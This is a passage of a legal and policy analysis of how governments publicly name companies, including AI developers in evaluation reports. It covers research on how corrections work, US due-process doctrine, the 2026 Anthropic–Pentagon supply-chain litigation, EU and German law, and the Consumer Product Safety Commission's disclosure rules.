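Germany's sprout warning in 2011 was better timed. On 5 June, Lower Saxony's agriculture minister publicly blamed a farm's sprouts for a deadly outbreak, although no laboratory had found the bacteria on them. The first tests came back negative the next day, but on 10 June the national authorities confirmed that he was right. The warning would have been reasonable even if he had been wrong, because people were still dying, sprouts are easy to avoid, and investigators had matched the farm's deliveries to several clusters of patients.

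When a model runs only on its developer's servers, an AI agency can call the developer and ask for a fix within hours. If the developer agrees, a public warning will prevent little further harm and can wait for a second test. An agency cannot call everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, so it has a stronger case for warning the public early.

### Whether corrections restore a reputation

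Psychologists have found that corrections weaken the influence of false information but rarely eliminate it. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Johnson and Seifert gave people a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers still blamed the paint and gas when asked about the fire, though less often if the correction gave another cause, such as arson.

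Walter and Tukachinsky combined 32 studies of this kind in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (2020). Corrections worked less well when the original source was credible, when people had heard the false claim repeatedly, and when the correction came late. All three are likely when a government agency makes the mistake. Corrections worked better when they came from whoever had made the false claim. This is a reason for the agency to issue its own retraction, as some laws require, instead of leaving the correction to the company.

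A correction may not fully restore a reputation, even among people who believe it. In Thorson's *Belief Echoes* (2016), people read a damaging claim about a politician and then a correction. Even those who accepted the correction thought less of the politician than people who had never read the claim.

These were mostly short experiments about invented events, and customers who buy a product every week have more reason to pay attention. Evidence from real markets is much weaker. The radish sprout growers told the Tokyo High Court in 2003 that their sales had not recovered after seven years. But Watanabe and colleagues note that investigators found O157 on radish sprouts from two other outbreaks in 1997, which would have put people off regardless of the ministry's announcement the year before.

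The Tokyo High Court limited the growers' damages to a million yen each, partly because it assumed, without citing evidence, that its ruling would restore most of their reputation. It was scathing about Kan eating raw sprouts, remarking that he underestimated the public's intelligence if he expected this to dispel a suspicion he had created himself.

The experiment with the warehouse fire suggests that Spain's cucumber growers had a better chance of recovering than Japan's sprout growers, because Germany gave the public another culprit within about two weeks, while nobody in Japan ever found one. An AI agency that wrongly blames a developer should also explain what happened, for example that a hosting company had removed the safeguards. CAISI changes the date on a page without describing the change, so readers would not learn that there had been a mistake.

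## What the law requires before a company is named

Japan's courts made the state pay damages for the way it announced its suspicions about radish sprouts, but American courts probably would not have. To win in court after a damaging announcement, a US company has to show that the government took away something the Constitution protects without giving it enough chance to object. It also has to find a law that lets a court hear the case. Companies whose only injury is bad publicity usually fail.

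### When damage to reputation counts

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth Amendment applies the same rule to the states. Companies count as persons for this purpose. It is harder to say whether a company's reputation counts as liberty or property.

In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), the Supreme Court seemed to require due process before the government publicly names someone. A police chief had posted a notice in every liquor shop in a Wisconsin town, forbidding the sale of alcohol to Norma Constantineau for a year because of her supposed drinking. Nobody had warned her or asked for her side. The Court held that officials must give notice and a hearing before branding someone in this way.

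*Paul v. Davis* (1976) narrowed the rule in *Wisconsin v. Constantineau*. Police in the Louisville area sent about 800 merchants a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included Edward Davis. He had been arrested for shoplifting but not convicted, and a judge dismissed the charge soon after the flyer went out. The Supreme Court held that harm to his reputation alone did not deprive him of liberty or property. Constantineau had won because the notice about her also took away her right to buy alcohol, while the flyer did not affect Davis's legal right to shop.

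Under the resulting rule, which lawyers call stigma-plus, official damage to reputation triggers due process only when it comes with the loss of some other legal right or status. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) described two ways a company can supply the "plus". It can show that it lost a benefit it had a legal right to, or that the stigma was severe enough to broadly shut it out of its trade.

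Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, succeeded in the first way. The Pentagon had put it on a public list of "Chinese military companies", and federal law makes listed companies ineligible for certain contracts, grants and loans. The government objected that Hesai had not identified any contract it wanted. Garcia replied that the disqualification was itself the loss, and that Constantineau, likewise, had not been asked whether she planned to buy alcohol that year.

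An official audit accused Trifax, a health-care contractor, of breaking labour law, and Trifax blamed the audit when it then failed to win several contracts. It lost its due process case in 2003 because no rule barred it from bidding and it was still winning other public work.

### How much procedure is enough

A company that has shown a protected interest still has to show that it deserved more procedure than it got. Courts decide this with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which a man who had lost his disability benefits argued that he should have had a hearing before the payments stopped. The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

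1. how much the decision matters to the person it affects;
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk;
3. what the extra safeguard would cost the government and the public.

Eldridge lost because he had been able to answer in writing and could have a full hearing later, and because the decision depended mostly on medical reports, which people can dispute on paper.

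To apply the test to a damaging evaluation, suppose Congress barred federal agencies from buying any model that failed a CAISI test. A bad report would then carry a legal penalty as well as a stigma, so the developer would have a great deal at stake. The risk of a mistake would depend on matters the developer knows well, such as which version the testers used and whether they had set it up properly. Showing the developer a draft could therefore prevent many errors. An oral hearing would add less, because people can dispute a benchmark score in writing, as they can a medical report.

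The third factor is mostly delay. Suppose that one report in ten contains a serious mistake, that a week with the draft would let developers catch half of these, and that a mistaken report costs a developer $30 million. The week then prevents an average loss of

(0.10 − 0.05) × $30 million = $1.5 million per report.

Giving the company a week's notice is worthwhile unless the delay would harm the public more than the notice would help. Judges consider how urgent the matter is, though they do not calculate the balance in this way. With Kimi K3, a week's notice would have delayed the testers until after Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, but a day's notice would not have.

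Secrecy is a weaker reason than urgency for naming a company without first hearing from it. The court in Hesai's case let the Pentagon withhold classified evidence but required it to show the company the unclassified evidence and accept a written response. An AI agency could similarly withhold a method of building weapons while disclosing the model version, settings and scoring.

### Getting a court to look at it

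Courts have long been reluctant to stop an agency before it acts. In 1948 the FDA seized 11 shipments of Nutrilite, a food supplement, because it thought the sales booklet made misleading health claims. The distributor argued that it should have had a hearing before so many seizures damaged its business. In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950) the Supreme Court ruled that a hearing when the seizure cases came to trial was enough. The justices compared the seizures to an indictment, which can ruin someone's name before any trial.

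This reasoning works only when a trial follows. If the FDA had simply issued a press release calling the booklet misleading, the distributor might never have got a hearing.

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the main law for challenging federal agencies, also makes it hard for a company to challenge a press release. It usually allows challenges only to "final agency action", which means the agency must have finished deciding and its action must have legal consequences. Lost sales don't count as legal consequences, because customers are free to buy or not.

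The tobacco industry went to court over a document much like a CAISI evaluation, a 1993 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) report that classified second-hand smoke as a cause of cancer. A trial judge struck down much of the report. In 2002 an appeals court dismissed the case because the report was not binding, even though local governments and employers had relied on it when they banned smoking.

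Courts will review a press release that lays down a rule. In *CropLife America v. EPA* (2003), the EPA had announced that it would no longer consider certain studies on human volunteers when it assessed pesticides. Manufacturers could challenge the announcement because it limited the evidence they could use.

Kevin Trudeau, who sold health products on television, settled with the FTC without admitting wrongdoing. The agency's press release announced that it had banned him from infomercials, and he sued, calling the release false and misleading. In *Trudeau v. FTC* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the government's immunity from suit did not block his request for an order against the agency, even if the press release was not final agency action. The court remarked that it had never treated a release of this kind as final. It then compared the release with the settlement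 and found nothing that would mislead a reasonable reader. A company might therefore have a stronger case against an agency that published something plainly false, but it would still need to identify a legal right that the falsehood had violated.

The company also cannot sue the United States for libel. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for many ordinary wrongs, such as careless driving by a postman, but excludes claims arising from libel, slander and misrepresentation. Federal officials are personally immune when they speak as part of their jobs. The leading case, *Barr v. Matteo* (1959), was about a press release. A newspaper could therefore owe damages for printing a false statement about a developer that an agency could issue without liability.

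### How the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic

The fullest test of these rules in AI began as a contract dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months, gave it a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

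The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes what happened next:

- On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or else invoke a law for compelling companies to supply goods essential to national security.
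- On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused.
- On 27 February, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He did this in a social media post that called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs".
- Hegseth followed with a post accusing Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal". He ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.
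- On 4 March, Anthropic received two letters designating it a supply chain risk, each under a different statute.

The Pentagon had never applied that label to an American company. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, law firms told clients to prepare alternatives, and deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars stalled.

Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to bring two cases, one in Washington and one in California, because Congress allows only the D.C. Circuit to hear challenges under one of the statutes.

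### The order of 26 March

On 26 March, the California judge, Rita Lin, granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, a temporary order for a party that is likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. She suspended the order for seven days so that the government could appeal. The Pentagon remained free to stop using Claude, according to the law-firm summary published by Chambers.

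Lin found three probable violations, the first of free speech. The government argued that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of anything the company said. Lin noted that the same restrictions had been in force from the start without anyone calling Anthropic untrustworthy. In its memorandum, the Pentagon complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

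The measures also probably violated section 3252 of the military procurement code, the statute covering the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. Lin thought the statute was aimed at covert attacks and that a company openly insisting on its terms is not a saboteur. The Pentagon had also skipped steps the statute required, such as explaining why milder measures would not be enough.

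On due process, the government argued that Anthropic had lost no protected interest, since it could still sell to private customers, and that officials had needed to act quickly. Lin rejected both arguments. Fifth Amendment liberty includes the freedom to follow one's chosen occupation without unreasonable government interference. Anthropic had lost its eligibility for federal contracts and subcontracts, and Hegseth's post had forbidden military contractors to deal with it. Lin relied on that loss of business freedom as the interest beyond reputation. She did not decide whether Anthropic also had a property right in its existing contracts.

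She saw no emergency either. The Pentagon had worked under the disputed terms for more than a year and was giving itself six months to remove Claude. Advance notice would also have let Anthropic respond to the memorandum's concern that it could switch off or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, the company had no access to models running on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic learned of the allegation only through the lawsuit.

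The government's lawyer conceded that Hegseth's post banning dealings with Anthropic had "absolutely no legal effect at all". Asked why Hegseth had announced the ban, the lawyer replied, "I don't know." Lin still treated the post as final agency action, because it was worded as final and immediately effective, and contractors had every reason to believe it. Otherwise, officials could escape review by issuing orders they had no authority to give.

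In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin decided for Anthropic on nearly everything (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). By then the government had backed away from its claim about remote access and relied mainly on its lack of trust in the company. Lin concluded that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic".

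The judge also narrowed the basis of her due process ruling. In March she had stressed that the measures might cripple Anthropic. The government later pointed to news of the company's growing revenue, but she discounted this because her injunction had been protecting the company. In August she relied on Anthropic's loss of the right to be considered for federal work and to deal with defence contractors, and left open whether the stigma alone had been severe enough. This reasoning is safer for a successful company, because the company need not prove that it is close to ruin.

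### The parallel case in Washington

In the Washington case, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. That case concerned the second letter, which relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military technology during a war.

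At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" from Anthropic, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer answered that if the government did not trust the model, it could choose not to buy it.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The judges disagreed mostly about the word "manipulate". The 2018 act covers the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilful control, without requiring a bad motive. On that reading, Anthropic qualified because it shapes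 what Claude will do each time it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the neighbouring words showed that Congress meant deceptive, subversive acts. She worried that any contractor with unwelcome terms could now count as a security threat.

The majority also rejected the constitutional claims, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a post on Bot Mutiny, a blog that follows AI lawsuits. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had needed to move fast and could hear Anthropic's side afterwards. The Pentagon sent its evidence on 19 March, Anthropic answered, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June.

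| Issue | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252: sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | 2018 act: "manipulate" does not require bad intent |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had it first; no emergency | A chance to answer afterwards was enough |
| Reason for the designation | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
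| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation upheld |

The different statutes explain the disagreement in the first row, and the Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of her statute. The statutes do not explain why the courts also disagreed about whether there had been an emergency and why the government acted, since both were judging the same few days in February and March.

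The Washington ruling is also hard to reconcile with Hesai's case, which other judges of the same court had decided 38 days earlier. Those judges refused to accept a general appeal to national security as a reason to postpone notice, or to assume that Hesai's answer would have changed nothing. One difference is that Anthropic did eventually get to answer, but it had to persuade an official who had already publicly accused it of betrayal and called his decision final. A hearing is worth much less when the official would have to embarrass himself to change his mind.

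On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). They had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they would probably agree to it. In three major cases since 2018, the court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive. Anthropic has so far defeated the broader bans and one designation, but the other designation still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. According to Bot Mutiny, Wired predicted that appeals in both cases could take years.

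### Why a bare test report is harder to challenge

Anthropic could sue because the government penalized the company as well as disparaging it. CAISI's reports on Chinese models carry no such penalties. If CAISI got a developer's jailbreak score badly wrong, the developer could still bid for contracts, sell its model and offer it for download. It would fail the stigma-plus test, which requires the loss of a legal right or status in addition to harm to reputation. It would also have no final agency action to challenge and no claim for libel.

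A developer's best hope of establishing a right to a hearing would be to link the report to a legal consequence. If a law automatically barred agencies from buying any model with a failing score, the case would resemble Hesai's, and the agency that wrote the report would owe the developer a hearing before publishing it. If agencies merely read the report and each decided to buy something else, the case would look more like Trifax's. The developer could instead try to prove that the stigma broadly shut it out of its trade, but few AI companies could do this while their products remained popular.

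A developer might do better with a free speech claim, which does not require a loss beyond damage to reputation. Suppose an American company criticised the Commerce Department and CAISI published a harsh evaluation of it the following week. The company could argue retaliation if it could show that its criticism was the reason. But courts are wary of treating official criticism by itself as retaliation, because politicians could then hardly answer their critics. In *Suarez Corporation Industries v. McGraw* (2000), one federal appeals court required a threat, coercion or intimidation suggesting that punishment would soon follow.

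The law therefore protects a company most when the government backs its words with a formal sanction, and least when the government uses publicity alone. Gellhorn made much the same complaint in 1973. An agency that wants to avoid hearings has some reason to prefer a press release to an order. But a press release will not keep a dangerous model off the market, whereas the June 2026 order directly forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

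### Chinese developers in American courts

DeepSeek would also have to show that it has constitutional rights that a government report could violate. Standing, the right to bring a case at all, should be easier to establish, since a company that loses American customers because of such a report has suffered a real injury.

The D.C. Circuit has held that a foreign organisation with no property or presence in the United States cannot claim due process. In 2001 it found that an Iranian opposition group had enough of a presence because it had an office in Washington and claimed an interest in a small bank account. Hesai had an American subsidiary, which sued alongside it, and was on a list that covers only companies operating in the United States. The judges treated Hesai as entitled to due process without discussing how much of a presence it needed.

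It is less clear whether DeepSeek has a right to due process. It has American users, but people can use its app or download its weights without the company having an office or an employee in the United States. No court appears to have decided whether having American users is enough. A free speech claim would face a similar difficulty, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

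The Administrative Procedure Act may be more useful, since a foreign company can rely on it without claiming constitutional rights. WuXi AppTec, a Chinese drug-research company on the same military list as Hesai, won a preliminary injunction under the act on 7 August 2026. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the judge found all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient. In *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia compared the listing to a scarlet letter with the message "keep away".

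A CAISI evaluation or the September advisory on distillation may convey a similar message, but neither automatically disqualifies a company from anything. DeepSeek could therefore prove that it had a presence in the United States and still lose, as Edward Davis did, because harm to reputation alone does not trigger due process protection.

A company that wins in court may get only limited relief. The court sent Hesai's case back so the Pentagon could hear the company properly, but left the company on the list in the meantime.

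### The right to be heard in Europe

European law starts with more protection for companies. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to be heard before an EU body takes an individual measure that would adversely affect them. Article 48 protects the presumption of innocence, and EU courts apply it to companies in competition cases.

The most important case on publicity is *Pergan v. Commission* (T-474/04), decided in 2007. The European Commission had fined several chemical companies for running a cartel. It did not fine Pergan, because too much time had passed, but it still described Pergan as a participant in the reasons for its decision. Before the decision was published, Pergan asked the Commission to remove those passages, and the Commission refused. The court ruled for Pergan because the company could not appeal against a decision that imposed nothing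 on it, so publishing the passages would have declared it guilty without giving it any chance to clear its name.

This is almost the reverse of *Paul v. Davis*, the American case, in which Davis lost because he had suffered no legal penalty. Pergan won its European case partly because it had received no penalty and so had nothing to appeal against.

A similar problem could arise with AI if the Commission fined a developer over a cyberattack and its decision also blamed a cloud company that had hosted the model but was not a party to the case. Under *Pergan*, the cloud company would have a good argument for removing its name from the published decision.

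The AI Act also requires the Commission to send developers of general-purpose models its preliminary findings and let them respond before fining them. Article 94 gives these developers the procedural rights in EU product-safety law, including the right to be given reasons for a measure and, except in urgent cases, to be heard before it is taken. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, which limits what they may reveal about a model but does not stop them from naming its developer.

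These requirements are less certain to cover a bare evaluation result. A test report is not obviously an "individual measure", and companies can generally ask the EU courts to annul only acts with legal effects, a limit much like the American one. But the EU's immunity is narrower than the US government's. In *Franchet and Byk v. Commission* (2008), two senior statistics officials won €56,000 after leaks and public statements portrayed them as guilty during ongoing investigations. Anthropic and OpenAI could cite that case if leaks about the investigations planned for December 2026 portrayed them as guilty, though they would have to prove that the Commission was responsible and that they had suffered damage.

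### Germany's time limit

German constitutional law addresses government warnings about products more directly. In 2002 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld a government list of wines containing diethylene glycol, a chemical used in antifreeze. It reasoned that a company has no right to stop the state from giving customers correct and objective information. An accurate test report by a German AI institute would have a good chance of being upheld on the same reasoning.

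The court was stricter on 21 March 2018, when it ruled on a law that required authorities to name food businesses if they had well-founded suspicions of certain violations. The duty applied even if nobody's health was in danger, and it covered hygiene breaches expected to bring a fine of at least €350. The court recognised that a public notice aimed at a particular business can damage it as much as a formal penalty, and treated the law as an interference with the freedom to carry on an occupation.

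It still accepted most of the law, because consumers had a legitimate interest in knowing and a business that breaks the rules has less claim to protection. But the authorities had to be accurate and to say whether and when the business had fixed the problem. The law was unconstitutional only because it set no limit on how long a notice could stay online. As a notice ages, it becomes less useful to customers while the harm to the business continues. The legislature responded with a six-month limit.

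AI test results go out of date even faster than kitchen inspections. CAISI's September 2025 findings about R1-0528 describe a model that DeepSeek has since replaced, but someone who searches for the company's name today may still find them. No American rule requires CAISI to take them down. A strict six-month limit would be a poor fit for an open-weight model, because people may keep running the flawed version for years. The better equivalent of the German rule would be to keep the result public, state clearly which version it applies to, and say whether later versions have the same flaw.

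### Whether companies deserve this protection

Due process for reputation began with individuals like Norma Constantineau, and it is fair to ask why a company worth billions should have it too. A corporation has no feelings to hurt, as Yadin points out in her defence of shaming. A frontier developer also has a press office, lobbyists and a large audience, so it can publish a rebuttal the same day if officials get something wrong. It can also use any procedural right to delay bad news about its products while the public keeps using them.

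The argument that companies have no feelings is weak because, as Yadin concedes, damage to a company also hurts its managers and staff. The argument that companies are powerful is better, but it applies to only some developers. Anthropic obtained a court order 17 days after it sued, with the help of a large legal team and supporting briefs from across the industry. A start-up with 20 employees might not survive long enough to be vindicated. A routine right to see the draft and reply would help the start-up far more than Anthropic, which can make itself heard anyway.

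Customers also have an interest in the government getting it right. If a mistaken report leads a hospital to replace a safe model with a worse one, patients are harmed along with the developer. Late warnings hurt customers too, and the law makes some allowance for this by letting officials act first in an emergency. The disagreement is over who has to prove that an emergency exists. In Hesai's case, the judges put that burden on the government and demanded specifics. In Anthropic's case, the Washington majority deferred much more to the Pentagon.

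Anthropic's experience is another reason to protect companies. Officials who can name a company without notice, evidence or a hearing can use that power against critics as easily as against dangerous products. Lin found that they had used it against Anthropic for its criticism. The D.C. Circuit disagreed about the motive, but on its account the government still publicly labeled the company a national security risk because it would not accept a contract term. Other AI companies negotiating with the Pentagon, including those with safe models, will have noticed this.

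## Procedures that make naming fairer, and what they cost

Courts seldom order a hearing for a company that an agency has harmed only through public statements. Most of the company's protection comes from procedures that legislatures and agencies have chosen to add. Some give the company notice and time to reply, others give it time to fix the problem, and all of them either delay information or keep some of it from the public.

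### What Recommendation 73-1 asked of agencies

ACUS wanted publicity to be factual, accurate and free of disparaging language. It thought an agency should publicise an investigation of a named party, or a pending case, only in limited circumstances:

- People face a significant risk to health or safety, or substantial economic harm, unless they hear immediately.
- People who might want to take part in the case, or whom it might affect, need to know about it.
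- The information is public anyway and the press is likely to report it.

Even when there is a danger, if a company could end it immediately by stopping what it is doing, the agency should, where feasible, give it the chance to stop instead of naming it. An agency that relies on untested allegations should say so prominently. If practicable, it should warn the company before publishing and give it time to prepare a response. If the statement proves wrong and the company asks for a correction, the agency should issue one in the same manner as the original.

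Advance notice would help an AI developer less than it seems to, because the advice covers only parties to an agency proceeding, and a developer whose model CAISI has tested is not a party to one. Notice also gives a company time to write its own statement, but no right to see the evidence or correct the agency's draft. A developer could prepare a press release without knowing that the testers had used the wrong version of its model.

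ACUS wrote to agencies to ask what they would do. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which had opened a few months earlier, replied to ACUS's chairman, Antonin Scalia, in September 1973. The CPSC was still drafting its procedures, but its statute already required notice and retractions.

The health department, which includes the FDA, adopted a rule in January 1976 that follows the recommendation closely. The rule adds that a release should explain, where appropriate, the nature of any studies and the sources of the data (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). This provision would suit an AI evaluation well. Corrections must go to every outlet that received the original, or as many as feasible. The rule was still in the code in June 2026 (eCFR, *Title 45*, 2026).

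The rule is partly outdated because its definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), covers statements "made to the news media", which might exclude web pages and social media posts. The department also decides for itself whether it has misled anyone. Cortez wanted judges to decide this, so he proposed that Congress treat publicity used as a punishment as final agency action, which courts can review. In return, Congress would give agencies stronger formal powers if they needed them.

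ACUS returned to the subject in 2015, when Cortez wrote a report for it on publicity in the internet era. *Agency Information Dissemination Recommendation Draft* (Bourns, 2015) followed in October, for a committee to discuss. The draft did not reach the full assembly that year. ACUS's *Notice of Public Meeting* (2015) lists three other proposals for December.

The recommendation the assembly adopted the following June covers only databases of consumer complaints. In *Adoption of Recommendations* (2016), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advises agencies to tell readers where complaints come from and whether anyone has verified them, and to let the companies respond or request corrections. ACUS left out press releases without explaining why, so its advice on those still dates from 1973.

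The one general way to ask for a correction is through the Information Quality Act of 2000, which requires federal agencies to consider requests to correct what they publish. DeepSeek could in principle use NIST's procedure for such requests to dispute a CAISI benchmark score. But NIST would judge the request itself, normally within 60 days, and a federal appeals court held in 2006 that the act creates no right to accurate information that a company can enforce in court.

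### Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act

The CPSC regulates about 15,000 kinds of product, from cots to hair dryers, and has to follow the most demanding American procedure for naming companies. The U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information* sets out the steps:

1. At least 15 days before disclosing information that would let the public readily identify a manufacturer, the CPSC notifies the company, as far as practicable, and sends it a summary.
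2. The company can comment. If it asks, the CPSC must generally publish its comments, or a summary of them, with the disclosure.
3. The CPSC takes reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate, and that disclosing it is fair in the circumstances and reasonably related to the purposes of the law.
4. If the company claims that a document is inaccurate and the CPSC disagrees, the CPSC gives at least five more days' notice. The company can ask a federal court to block the disclosure, but it has to show that the CPSC failed to take the reasonable steps.
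5. If the CPSC publishes something inaccurate or misleading that reflects badly on a product or company, it must take reasonable steps to retract it in an equivalent manner.

The CPSC can shorten both notice periods by publishing a finding that public health and safety require it. It can skip the first four steps if it has reasonable cause to believe the product breaks a safety rule, or if it has gone to court over an imminent hazard. If it drops a formal case, it must publicise the end of the case in the same way it publicised the start.

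The original 1972 law gave companies 30 days' notice. In 1981 Congress added the second notice and the right to sue, after complaints that the CPSC was "regulating by press release". In 2008, a year after a wave of lead-paint toy recalls, Congress cut the first notice from 30 days to 15 and the second from ten to five. It also required courts to rule within 30 days when the CPSC asks for an urgent decision.

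The procedure covers more than press releases. In *CPSC v. GTE Sylvania* (1980), consumer groups had used the Freedom of Information Act to request accident reports about televisions, and the manufacturers sued to stop the CPSC from releasing them. The Supreme Court unanimously held that section 6(b) also applies when the agency answers a records request.

That ruling created a lot of work. Gregg (2019), in *Delay and Secrecy*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that the CPSC sent manufacturers 6,639 notices in 2014. If somebody requests a document that mentions 20 companies, staff prepare 20 copies, each with the other 19 names blacked out. CAISI published about six evaluations of named models in a year, so a notice rule for AI that covered only what the agency itself chose to publish would require little paperwork.

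In 2008 Congress also created a public database of injury reports that is exempt from section 6(b). The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Information Disclosure Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act* (2023) gives an example of where the exemption ends. The CPSC could announce without notice that the database had received 15 reports of harm from a company's lamp. If it also told people to stop using the lamp, it would have to notify the company first.

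### Whether section 6(b) delays warnings

Gregg's main example is the Rock 'n Play, a sloping Fisher-Price baby sleeper. In May 2018 the CPSC warned parents about deaths in "inclined sleep products" without naming any brand. Its staff later sent Consumer Reports unredacted data by mistake, and the magazine found at least 19 deaths linked to the Rock 'n Play. The CPSC and Fisher-Price named the product in April 2019, one day before the magazine published its findings. Fisher-Price recalled 4.7 million sleepers four days after publication.

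The case of IKEA's dressers took longer. The CPSC had warned about furniture tipping over since 2009, but it first named the dressers in July 2015, after two children had died. IKEA recalled them in June 2016, after more deaths.

A 15-day notice period alone cannot explain a silence of ten months, let alone six years. The CPSC could have shortened the notice period, and for some of that time it may not have known enough to blame a particular product. Gregg says only that section 6(b) is the likely reason for the vague wording in 2018. Still, an agency with a small staff may well choose a vague warning over an argument with a manufacturer's lawyers, and counting notices would not show how often that happens.

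A stricter rule in the same section may do more harm. If a company itself reports a possible defect, the CPSC generally cannot disclose the report unless it has filed a complaint, reached a settlement, received the company's consent or found that public safety requires disclosure. Congress added the public safety exception only in 2008.

The CPSC can publish over a company's objection, and it has usually won when companies sued, so Gregg is also wrong to claim that section 6(b) gives companies an effective veto. In *Danara v. CPSC* (1982), a judge refused to block a warning about squeeze toys after four infants had choked on similar ones, and held that the company had no right to a hearing. In a 1989 case about dolls, the court found that a CPSC press release had violated section 6(b) but refused to order a retraction, because the release was not inaccurate or misleading.

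The CPSC overruled companies' claims of inaccuracy 203 times in 2014, or about once for every 33 notices. Gregg does not report how often the agency accepted such claims, so the figure can't show whether the notices helped catch many mistakes.

Mintz's *Consumer Product Safety Act, Section 6(b)*, an unsigned defence of the law, blames delays on the agency's own investigations. It adds that many of those investigations find no hazard, and that companies would report less if unproven suspicions became public.

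Gentine (2019), a lawyer who defends the section, makes this argument more precisely in *The CPSC and Consumer Product Information* by comparing the CPSC with NHTSA, the car safety regulator. Carmakers must notify NHTSA once they have identified a safety defect, while other manufacturers must tell the CPSC about any information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a defect exists. The CPSC therefore holds many more reports of suspected defects that may prove unfounded.

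Gentine also says the CPSC can avoid section 6(b) altogether by discussing a category of product instead of a brand. But the CPSC did this with inclined sleepers, and Gregg doubts that many parents would have recognised the term.

The CPSC has struggled to relax even its own regulations under the law. It proposed changes in 2014 and received 24 comments. Seven consumer groups supported the changes, while trade associations predicted misleading disclosures and less cooperation from companies. The CPSC issued a revised proposal nine years later.

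The CPSC can act quickly when it chooses to. On 18 March 2021, Peloton announced that a child had died in an accident involving its Tread+ treadmill. On 17 April, the CPSC told people with small children or pets to stop using the machine, citing 39 incidents. Peloton had not agreed to the warning and called it inaccurate and misleading. On 5 May, Peloton recalled about 125,000 machines, and its chief executive admitted that the company had been wrong to resist. The company later paid a penalty of about $19 million, partly for reporting the danger late.

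The CPSC now issues dozens of warnings a year without the company's agreement. Many concern overseas sellers that ignored the agency's messages or refused to recall a product. An AI agency would need a similar rule for a developer that never replies.

### Time to repair before publication

US audit firms get a year to fix some faults in private. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, inspects the firms that audit listed companies. It publishes the mistakes it finds in individual audits under the audit firm's name, without naming the client. But for 12 months, it withholds its criticisms of a firm's quality controls, such as how the firm supervises staff. If the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction in that time, the board never publishes the criticisms.

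This gives firms a strong reason to fix a fault, because a firm that does will not be named for it. Embarrassment seems to matter to at least some firms. The accounting researcher Albert Nagy found in 2014 that small audit firms lost clients after the board published such criticisms.

The public may learn of a fault very late or not at all. In October 2011, the board published quality criticisms of one of the four largest firms for the first time, disclosing what it had found at Deloitte in 2007. Investors relied on Deloitte's audits in the meantime.

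Firms can also prepare for the inspection instead of improving their work. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 after its staff obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. An AI developer with a year to fix a fault would have the same temptation, so the agency would need to retest with tasks the developer had never seen.

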